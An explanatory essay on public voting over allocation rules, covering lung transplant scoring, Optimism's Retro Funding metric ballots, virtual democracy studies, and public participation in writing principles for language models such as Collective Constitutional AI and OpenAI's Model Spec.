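The score that took effect in March 2023 used the weights in the top left of this table. Doubling the weight on urgency would have reduced simulated waiting-list deaths by 29, while equal weights sent more lungs to people likely to live long with them. Choosing between these options is another remaining question of values. The committee decided it after seeing the simulation results, but the 196 participants had answered before anyone ran the simulations.

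The adopted balance between urgency and survival is much closer to the public's than to the committee's first answers. The exercise may have influenced this, but the new score also measured survival over five years instead of one, and committee members had said that a longer period would change their answers.

The adopted percentages can't be applied without a scale for scoring each factor. Being under 18 is a yes-or-no matter, so every child gets all 20 points and every adult gets none. Urgency's 25 points are spread over a range, and two adults might differ by only a few of them. In practice, being under 18 can easily make more difference to a score than urgency does, even though its weight is smaller.

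### Corrections after the vote

Blood type accounted for five of the 15 points for biology. Patients with type O can only receive type O lungs, while other patients can often receive them too. The old policy usually put patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new score dropped that preference and gave patients points according to how hard they were to match (OPTN, 2023). Valapour and colleagues' simulations predicted that type O patients' share of transplants would rise from 46% to about 51%.

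Transplants for type O patients instead fell from 646 to 601, according to the network's six-month monitoring report, while lung transplants as a whole rose by 11.2% (Medical Xpress, 2024). *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) traces the problem to an error in the simulation that had supported the policy. The death predictions warrant some caution for the same reason.

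According to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), public comment on the repair ran for two weeks, and the board approved it on 22 September 2023. Five days later, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), type O patients began to receive 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The repair changed the scale that converted blood type into points, but not the weights. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reports that lung-only transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months.

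Participants in the 2020 exercise did not vote on this scale and would have had little to say about it. Yet it determined who got lungs, and a mistake in it undid part of the weights' intended effect. A city that lets residents vote on weights should therefore also publish the scales, and check after a few months whether each group is faring as forecast.

The low weight on distance also meant that organs travelled further. The median distance between donor and transplant hospital rose from 193 nautical miles under the old policy to 379 after the new score began and 417 after the blood type repair. At the 2020 meeting, a committee member had wanted to show participants their exchange rates so that they could compare their preferences with what they were willing to do in practice. Procurement organisations also began to skip patients on the ranked list more often, which reduces the effect of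 a vote on the formula. HRSA (2026) cites this increase in out-of-sequence allocation as a reason to revise the policy.

In May 2026, HRSA (2026) announced that new lung weights were in force. The OPTN's board had changed the weights by emergency action to reduce travel, and the public could comment on the broader revision until 3 July. Patient groups had already objected in a joint letter in February (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). They asked when the changes would start and how patients would hear about them, and raised concerns about the treatment of the lung committee's unanimous recommendations.

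UNOS had expected every other organ to get a score like the one for lungs. But after a review of out-of-sequence allocation, HRSA told the OPTN to pause related work on such scores until it had corrected the problems (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). The lung score is still in use, with weights that officials changed, but the plan to extend it to other organs has stalled.

### Sixteen metrics on one ballot

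Optimism let its voters set numerical weights in Round 4 of Retro Funding, the year before it offered them three finished algorithms. In June and July 2024, they divided 10 million OP among projects that had built applications on Optimism's blockchains. *A deep dive on impact metrics for Retro Funding 4* (2024) explains that voters in the previous round had to name an amount for each of more than 500 projects. In Round 4, voters instead chose among 16 metrics and weighted them, and the weights formed a function that scored about 200 projects.

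One voter published a complete ballot in the forum thread *Retro Funding 4*. The voter gave 50% of the weight to the transaction fees users pay, because those fees fund the programme. The rest went to the number of transactions (25%), daily active addresses (10%), monthly active addresses (10%) and recurring addresses (5%).

In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone analysed the votes, which were public. Of about 130 eligible voters, 108 voted, and the median ballot used five metrics. Transaction fees received the most weight, 19%, although a metric for bringing in new "trusted" users appeared on more ballots. A project in the top 10% received nine times as much as the median project. Cervone sorted the voters into three blocs. About a quarter put nearly half their weight on fees, and if everyone had voted as they did, the ratio would have been 16. A bloc of just over 20%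 preferred a flatter distribution, and its ballots would have produced a ratio of six. The remaining voters spread their weight more widely.

The flatter bloc relied on a change of scale. Four of the metrics appeared on the ballot twice, once as plain numbers and once as logarithms, which shrink the gaps between large and small projects. On the plain scale, a project with 1,000 transactions earns a tenth as much as one with 10,000. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, its review of the round, says that the logarithmic version would give it half as much. A simple logarithm would give it three quarters, and the result is half only if the scale starts at 100 transactions. According to the review, voters did not clearly understand what choosing a logarithm implied. That isn't surprising, since the same weight on "transactions" could give the smaller project a tenth, half or three quarters as much as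 the larger one.

Voters liked the method in other ways. They spent two hours on average, down from 16 in the previous round, and 71% of those surveyed thought it measured impact more accurately than reviewing projects one by one. They rated their satisfaction with the results 4.8 out of 7. They disagreed about the voting page, which showed how projects scored on each metric. Like the Season 7 previews, it helped voters judge the options but also let them build a ballot around their favourite projects.

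Voters' weights did not always match the preferences they had stated. In a survey before the vote, 39% preferred to reward the quality of activity on the network and 16% its growth. On the ballots, growth metrics received 41% of the weight and quality metrics 9%. Cervone offers several explanations. Only 38 voters had answered the survey, some may have changed their minds, and the available quality metrics were weak. If the last explanation is right, the weights partly reflected what voters thought of the metrics, and voters may still have cared about quality as much as before.

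### Medians with more than two goals

With 16 weights, the median method also needs adjusting, because the medians may not add up to 100%, and scaling them to fit can let a voter gain by lying. Suppose three voters divide 100% among three goals. The first wants 60, 20 and 20, the second wants 40, 50 and 10, and the third wants 40, 10 and 50. The medians are 40, 20 and 20, which add up to only 80, and scaling them up gives 50, 25 and 25. If the first voter instead claims to want 80, 10 and 10, the medians become 40, 10 and 10, which scale up to about 67, 17 and 17. That result is closer to what she really wants.

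*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that none of the voting methods in Optimism's first four rounds was strategyproof. It reports that Round 4 took a median for each project, scaled the medians to fit the budget, and applied a maximum and a minimum payment.

They recommend a method that lets Moulin's phantom votes move. With three voters there are four phantoms, and each has the same value for every goal. Each goal gets the median of its three votes and four phantoms. The phantoms start at 0 and rise at different speeds until these medians add up to 100. In the example, they can stop at 0, 30, 60 and 90, which gives 40 to the first goal and 30 to each of the others. If the first voter claims to want 80, 10 and 10, the result stays the same.

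The method is strategyproof if voters judge a result by adding up how far each number is from the one they wanted. Briman and colleagues prefer a version that minimises the total of these distances across all voters, but it can disadvantage minorities. If two voters want all the money to go to one goal and a third voter wants it all to go to another, the third voter's goal gets nothing, while the mean would give it a third of the money. Another version of the phantoms protects that third and is also strategyproof, but with many goals and few voters it can pick a result that everyone would agree to change.

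In simulations with Round 4 data, the researchers' preferred version was harder to manipulate than Optimism's methods. It often performed almost the same as the medians Optimism had used on fairness and on how well the result matched a benchmark. The study treats Round 4's voters as if they had divided tokens among projects directly, but they had weighted metrics, so its results apply only loosely to a ballot on weights.

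A strategyproof method removes the reason to lie about a weight, but voters still have to know which weight they want. In Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Cervone concludes from Rounds 2 to 5 that people are good at judging which of two things is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. He adds that they reveal their true opinions only after seeing a result, like the committee member who wanted to answer again after seeing the weights converted into miles.

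## Learning each voter's rule from judgements on cases

A resident who can't say whether a weight should be 0.4 or 0.6 may still be sure that Ana should get the next ten hours before Ben. If she judges a few dozen such pairs, software can estimate which weights would explain her answers and apply them to applicants she has never seen. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, describe a way of making decisions from such estimates, known as *virtual democracy*:

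1. Each voter compares pairs of example cases.
2. Software fits a model of each voter's preferences to her answers.
3. When a real case comes up, each voter's model ranks the options as she would probably have ranked them.
4. A voting method turns the predicted rankings into a decision.

Residents would answer the questions once, and their models would then take part in all 2,000 decisions a month. Nobody would have to write a formula or read Ana's medical file.

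### Three voters and three applicants

The simplest model gives each applicant a weighted sum of her features plus some random noise:

score = *w*₁ × (severity) + *w*₂ × (benefit per hour) + *w*₃ × (time waited) + noise.

The noise accounts for people sometimes answering the same question differently. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of this kind, with normally distributed noise. For each voter, the software looks for the weights that make her answers most probable.

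Suppose the city rates every feature from 0 to 1, and a third applicant, Cleo, has waited longest. Ana scores 0.9 for severity, 0.1 for benefit and 0.4 for waiting. Ben scores 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2. Cleo scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The software has fitted weights for three voters.

| Voter | Weights | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.55 | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
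| Omar | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Ben, Cleo, Ana |
| Lena | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.80 | Cleo, Ana, Ben |

Under the Borda count, Cleo gets 4 points, Ana 3 and Ben 2, so the hours go to Cleo.

A quicker method is to average the three voters' weights and score each applicant once. Cleo still wins, but Ben now comes second because Omar's model scores him so highly. Two of the three models rank Ana above Ben, so any leftover hours would go to Ana under the Borda count but to Ben under averaging.

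Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently. With the weights in the table, Mia would choose Ana over Cleo 56% of the time. If she were more consistent, the software might fit weights of 7, 2 and 1, and she would choose Ana 92% of the time. Her ranking would be the same, but she would have ten times as much influence on the average. The Borda count uses only her ranking, so her vote would count the same in both cases.

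### Why Kahng and colleagues favour the Borda count

The models will sometimes be wrong, and these errors affect some voting methods more than others. Suppose 100 voters rank ten applicants, with 55 putting Ana first and Ben second, and 45 putting Ben first and Ana last. Suppose also that the models put neighbouring applicants in the wrong order 15% of the time. About eight of the 55 voters' models will then wrongly place Ben above Ana. Almost none of the other 45 will make the opposite mistake, because those voters rank Ana nine places below Ben. The models therefore predict that Ana loses to Ben by 53 to 47, when she would actually win by 55 to 45.

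The Borda count barely changes. On the true rankings, Ben has 845 points and Ana has 495. With the eight mistakes, Ben has 853 and Ana has 487.

Kahng and colleagues prove that errors can mislead any method that follows majorities between pairs in this way, even when the majorities are large. With the Borda count, the chance that errors reverse the order of two options shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows, provided the options' average scores are far enough apart. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, most reversals involved options with similar scores.

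The proof shows that predicted rankings usually give the same Borda winner as true ones, but not that the Borda winner should get the hours. In the example, Ana is the first choice of 55 of the 100 voters, yet she would lose the Borda count even if every model were perfect. The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If none of the models has a feature for living alone, they will all undervalue the same applicants, and adding voters won't correct the error.

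Another drawback of the Borda count is that adding or removing other options can change the winner, as an example from Noothigattu and colleagues shows. Suppose half the models rank five applicants in the order Ana, Cleo, Dev, Ben, Eve, and the other half in the order Ben, Eve, Ana, Cleo, Dev. Ana wins. If Cleo and Dev withdraw, Ben wins, although no model has changed its ranking of Ana and Ben. Averaged weights avoid this, because each applicant's score depends only on that applicant's features.

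### Fourteen answers about a self-driving car

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The features include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The data contained about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, an average of about 14 each.

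Running 1.3 million models for each decision would take too long in a car, so the researchers averaged them into one. The averaged model's choice matched the result of a Borda count over a sample of the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

Those figures show that the average summarises the models well, but they don't show how accurately each model describes its voter. The researchers could test that only on simulated voters. With ten features, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right collective winner 84% of the time, and 100 comparisons did so 92% of the time. With 20 features, the figures fell to 75% and 88%. Moral Machine has 23 features and only 14 answers per person, so many different sets of weights would fit a person's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers, and report that later work predicted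 answers better by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) deals with the shortage by fitting one model per country instead of one per person. It also warns that averaging can give minorities too little weight. Suppose 60% of a city's residents care only about severity and 40% only about benefit per hour. Averaging gives severity a weight of 0.6 and benefit per hour a weight of 0.4. If every decision is between a very severe case and a very preventable one, the first group wins every time. A method that kept the models separate and tracked which group had won before could decide for the second group about 40% of the time.

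*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that using Moral Machine as a benchmark for ethical decisions treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. This is a strong objection to the claim that the car's choice is ethical because most people agree with it. It matters less if the aim is a fair compromise between people who disagree, although website visitors who chose to play are an odd group to base that compromise on. Noothigattu and colleagues doubt whether a victim's gender or profession should count. They meant the system only for cases where every technical and legal solution had failed.

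### Who gets the surplus food

The most thorough trial had far fewer voters and asked them much more. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose each donation's recipient by hand, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations.

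There were 23 voters: three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). The people who eat the food had no vote, because the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the deliveries work and because the charity had no contact details for them. Each voter compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and a few other features. Thirteen voters later compared 50 to 100 more pairs.

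All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights the participants suggested and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Share of the vote | Members | Votes per member (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

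The researchers then reran the allocation of 1,760 donations from 2018 with the 23 models and the Borda count. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's choices. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food was 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

We can learn little about the voters' models from the more even distribution, since choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly. The models' main benefit was sending more food to poorer areas without lengthening the trips. But the rerun only simulated deliveries. It took account of opening hours and types of food, but it couldn't test whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. Lee and colleagues planned to test the system in the field next, with staff still making the final choice from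 12 recommendations.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used comparisons more narrowly, so that the public's judgements could break ties in a kidney exchange. In such an exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often finds several sets that allow the same number.

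They first asked 100 people online which attributes of a patient should count, and kept the three most popular: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They then combined two values of each attribute to make eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. They picked the healthy young light drinker 94% of the time, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 6% of the time.

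Freedman and colleagues fitted one model to everyone's answers together. It gives each type of patient a score *p*, and the chance that a random participant prefers type *i* to type *j* is

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

The healthy young light drinker scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this method involves no vote, because it doesn't learn a separate model for each person. They also object to using such scores as measures of benefit. If 90% of people would save a young patient before an old one, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much.

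Using the scores only to break ties removes most of this problem. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated results hardly changed. If the scores could also override the number of transplants, one healthy young light drinker would outweigh four otherwise similar patients with cancer in remission, a trade-off nobody in the study had been asked about.

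The scores only broke ties, but they greatly affected some patients' chances of a match. Over five simulated years, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. With them, it matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

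Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and doctors. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addresses the differences between people that a single set of scores leaves out.

### Whether the model represents the voter

Virtual democracy relies on people's answers to imaginary cases, and those answers can change as people think. One volunteer at the food charity noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When the researchers asked him to write down a scoring rule, he decided that size shouldn't matter. He then answered new comparisons to train a model that reflected this decision. Participants in the kidney study answered 28 questions online in an average of seven minutes, which gave them little chance to notice such inconsistencies.

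How voters are asked also affects their answers. One member of the charity's staff thought about travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She eventually chose the model trained on her comparisons, because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Someone else in her job might reasonably have chosen the written rule.

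Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90%. In Lee and colleagues' table of 14 voters, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of answers to 50 new comparisons, and the hand-written rules predicted 78%. Accuracy varied widely between voters. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, while her own rule was right 80% of the time.

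The voters also didn't judge the models by accuracy alone. Of the 15 who compared their two models, ten chose the learned one and five chose the rule they had written. One of the five, the director of a shelter and food pantry, rejected his learned model even though it was more accurate, at 90% against 76%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. The other four said their learned models reflected things they disagreed with or weighed the features badly.

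A model can also predict a choice without capturing the reason for it. Suppose two people choose light drinkers over heavy drinkers for a kidney transplant. One thinks heavy drinkers are to blame for their illness, and the other thinks a new kidney won't last as long in them. The software would fit the same weight on drinking for both people. If doctors found that past drinking doesn't affect how long the kidney lasts, the second person would change her mind, but her model would still give heavy drinkers lower priority.

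So voters need to be able to inspect and correct their models. Lee and colleagues showed people graphs of both models and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the voter. But only 15 of the 23 voters reached this step. The final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight voters who had never checked theirs. Four of the six donors were among those eight.

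A voter could also train her model dishonestly. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely to benefit her, since each model affects many unpredictable decisions and no voter controls the result. Their argument is convincing for a single donation, but less so for a small food pantry that always favours small organisations, or a resident who always favours applicants with her own diagnosis.

### Predicting votes that nobody cast

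Language models could make virtual democracy much less work. A resident might describe her views in a few paragraphs, and a language model would rank the applicants for her. It could consider things that nobody had turned into a number, such as how much she values a carer she knows. The city could test the model as Lee and colleagues tested theirs, by asking residents to judge new pairs and counting how many of their answers it predicted correctly. The city should also repeat some old pairs, because if a resident contradicts herself one time in ten, that limits how accurately any model can predict her answers.

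The vote could be distorted even if the result on that test is good. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studies online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where thousands of people join a discussion and nobody can review every opinion. The platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes. In the experiments, models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of agreement and disagreement.

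For example, suppose 60 of 100 residents support evening visits and 40 oppose them, and two models each predict 90 of the 100 correctly. The first gets six supporters and four opponents wrong, so it predicts 58 in favour. The second gets ten opponents wrong and predicts 70. If the change needs a two-thirds majority, it would pass on the second model's predictions but fail on the residents' own votes. A city that used language models in place of voters should therefore publish the models' accuracy for each group of residents, and check the predicted totals against a sample of real votes.

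### A vote without a visible rule

Optimism's badgeholders could read the algorithms on their ballot, but the food charity's voters had no single formula to read, because each recommendation came from 23 models and a Borda count. They could see graphs of their own models and of each group's average. The staff's screen also showed each recommended organisation's score, how each group had ranked it, and the features that made it stand out. Participants generally thought the process was fair, and almost all were glad that a person would make the final choice. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

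Her reaction shows why people need to see more than their own models. Residents who approve their own models have given the city detailed instructions, but they haven't agreed to the rule the city produces by combining those models. If nobody has written that rule down, they also can't campaign against it or vote to repeal it.

The city could instead use the models to draft a rule. It could rescale the weights so that every resident counts equally, average them, and publish the formula with a sample of the decisions it would make. That formula could go on the ballot beside Admissions and Need. The formula would lose some detail and could still disadvantage minorities, but residents could see this before they voted.

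## Votes on written principles for language models

Many residents would find a sentence easier to judge than a formula. A program that scores applicants can't use the instruction "give the hours to the people who need them most", but a language model can at least try to follow it, because it takes instructions in ordinary words. Residents can therefore vote on principles written in plain sentences and leave the model to apply them.

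A developer can give a language model its principles in two ways. The quick way is to add the text to every request, so that the model processes it before answering. The other is to train the model until it behaves as the principles require even when nobody includes them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its training method *Constitutional AI* and the list of principles a *constitution*. The central steps are:

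1. The model receives a prompt, often one that invites a harmful answer, and writes two responses.
2. A model compares the responses using one of the principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks one.
3. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that wins.

In ordinary feedback training, people make the choices in the second step, so it is a sort of voting. With a constitution, people influence the model earlier, through the text, so the wording matters. According to *C3AI* (2025), in earlier experiments a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

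### From 1,127 suggestions to a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic ran a public process with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to try a constitution based on the preferences of people who did not work at Anthropic. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe the result was the first language model trained on principles that the public supplied.

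They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't match the sample by race. They screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

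The team kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything it thought a constitution couldn't control. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. That was a fair technical judgement about a chatbot in 2023. But a model that can send email could report its user to the police, and many people would want a vote on whether it should.

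Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The groups had 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the 1,002 people the team reports. Each statement's score was

(share of the first group that agrees) × (share of the second group that agrees).

Two invented statements show how this differs from counting everyone together.

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone together | Score |
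|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement would enter the constitution and the first would not, even though more people agree with the first. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. That is only partly fair, because a principle backed by everyone in the larger group still needed the support of more than 72% of the smaller one. The smaller group could therefore block a principle, but it couldn't add one that the larger group disliked. A minority of 10% spread evenly across both groups could neither block nor add a principle, because a statement that everyone else supported would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The public constitution does include a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, but that is because both groups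 approved of it.

The team added the highest-scoring statements to the public constitution until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. The team thought a text of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it meant that the number of public ideas included depended on a document the public hadn't written. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the resulting cut-off.

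In the final editing step, staff split statements that contained several ideas, merged those that overlapped and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people did the splitting and merging independently and then settled their differences. An idea that appears in more principles has more influence on training, so merging statements can change that influence. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution. In the public constitution, the team tried to include each idea once, regardless of how many people had suggested it or how strongly they felt.

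### What the public constitution changed

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and over half its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour. To see whether these differences mattered, Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept the other data, the settings and the random seeds the same.

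The models were about equally capable. The public's model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. Raters found them about equally helpful. However, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

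The result on harm is harder to interpret. The models' ratings differed by 22 points, which means one would win about 53% of direct comparisons, and the difference was barely statistically significant. In the study's text, a higher rating is better and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution has the higher one, but the table labels the same numbers "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

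The models also differed in which questions they answered. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. On political questions, however, the public's model seems to have declined more often. Huang and colleagues attribute both behaviours to the constitution's emphasis on objectivity, which favours scientific evidence and, where there is none, reticence. That is a reasonable reading of "objective", but someone who voted for objectivity might equally have wanted a summary of each party's best arguments.

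These comparisons show that changing the text can change the model, but not that the model follows each principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had investigated how far a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. The texts also differed in several ways, so the lower bias could come from the principles on impartiality, the one on disability or the more positive wording. Repeating the training with one principle removed at a time would help separate these explanations, but would require many more models.

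### Asking about answers instead of principles

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a long document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI started by asking about 1,000 people to judge particular answers, without requiring them to read the Model Spec. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

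Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good response. OpenAI then gave the same responses to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank them according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

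OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec, so the 80% doesn't measure the effect of the Spec alone. Having the model rank the responses with and without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the text.

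OpenAI tried two ways of finding changes that would close the largest gaps. In one, a model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed some things the automated version missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response if there were many more participants.

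The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, which adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives examples:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician, unless it exploits people's particular characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted | Clarifies the existing policy |
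| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had a fair reason for not treating the rankings as binding. Participants judged each response by itself, and someone who likes one tailored political message hasn't considered what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them. But the same gap in the evidence exists when OpenAI accepts a proposal. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It acknowledges this and adds that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough.

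OpenAI still makes the decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public criticism and exercises like the one in 2025 inform their work. The public is therefore in a similar position to the 196 people who weighted the reasons for a lung transplant, whose answers a committee could use or ignore. Anthropic's participants had more direct influence because their votes selected the statements, but the resulting constitution went into a model built for a research comparison.

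OpenAI also expects public input to change the Spec's highest-ranking principles least. Gabriel argued nearly the opposite, that an AI's most fundamental principles need the strongest endorsement from the people who live with them. OpenAI's top-level principles are mostly prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic or physical harm, breaches of the law and interference with the model's chain of command. A company understandably wouldn't let a survey of 1,000 people remove its ban on helping to build bombs. That concern supports a high threshold for changing such principles, but a city or country could hold a vote with a high threshold.

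### Agreed words and disputed cases

Suppose all 21 residents vote for "give the hours to the people who need them most". Ana's supporters take "need" to mean severe disability, so they expect her to get the last ten hours. Ben's supporters take it to mean the harm that extra care would prevent, so they expect those hours to go to him. The vote is unanimous, but the residents disagree as much as before. The language model has to use one reading, and half the residents may feel that it has ignored the vote.

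High agreement on principles may therefore be less reassuring than it looks. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was by subtracting from 1 the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score a statement gets if 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass. They took this as a sign of common ground that might cross party lines. Some of it probably is, but few people will vote against an AI being respectful if they don't know what it would refuse to tell them. The researchers warn that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to implement it, and they suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour.

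Two popular principles can conflict. In one of OpenAI's prompts, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership wants to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analyses the criteria that the 2025 participants rated or wrote. On average, raters wanted the model to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which is hard to do. If people vote on each principle separately, both will pass and someone else will have to resolve the conflict. The Anthropic experiment left such conflicts to the model, and Huang and colleagues accept that choosing trade-offs needs much more human input.

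OpenAI's Model Spec resolves some conflicts by giving each instruction a level of authority, and a higher level prevails over a lower one. A user's request to be insulted for fun generally outranks the default policy against abuse, but no request outranks the safety rules. The Spec also covers particular conflicts, such as the one between honesty and warmth when a white lie would please someone. Under the Spec, the model should be polite without lying. OpenAI wants the text to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". Whether the model may tell white lies would make a much better ballot question than honesty or warmth alone, because a voter can't support both sides.

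### How much power the drafters have

After cleaning, the data from OpenAI's participants contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues published both the full set and a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. To make the shorter version, language models and human reviewers reworded criteria about what to avoid as positive ones, merged duplicates, and looked for the highest-rated set that didn't conflict.

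The short list for the manager's question omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone. Under this list, the model should warn him about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, describe the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements for men only. Each item is easy to defend, but only the full version shows that participants wanted two things that are hard to combine. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

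Even the full version needs a method for combining ratings. Participants rated each criterion from −10, for something to avoid, to 10, for something to do. To score a response, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest score any response could achieve. A criterion's weight is

(average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. Only the person who wrote a new criterion could rate it, so if she gave it a 10, it would have the same weight as the one rated by 16 people. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that their formula is the best, and they published the data partly so that others could try alternatives. In a binding vote, someone would have to choose the formula before seeing whose criteria it favoured.

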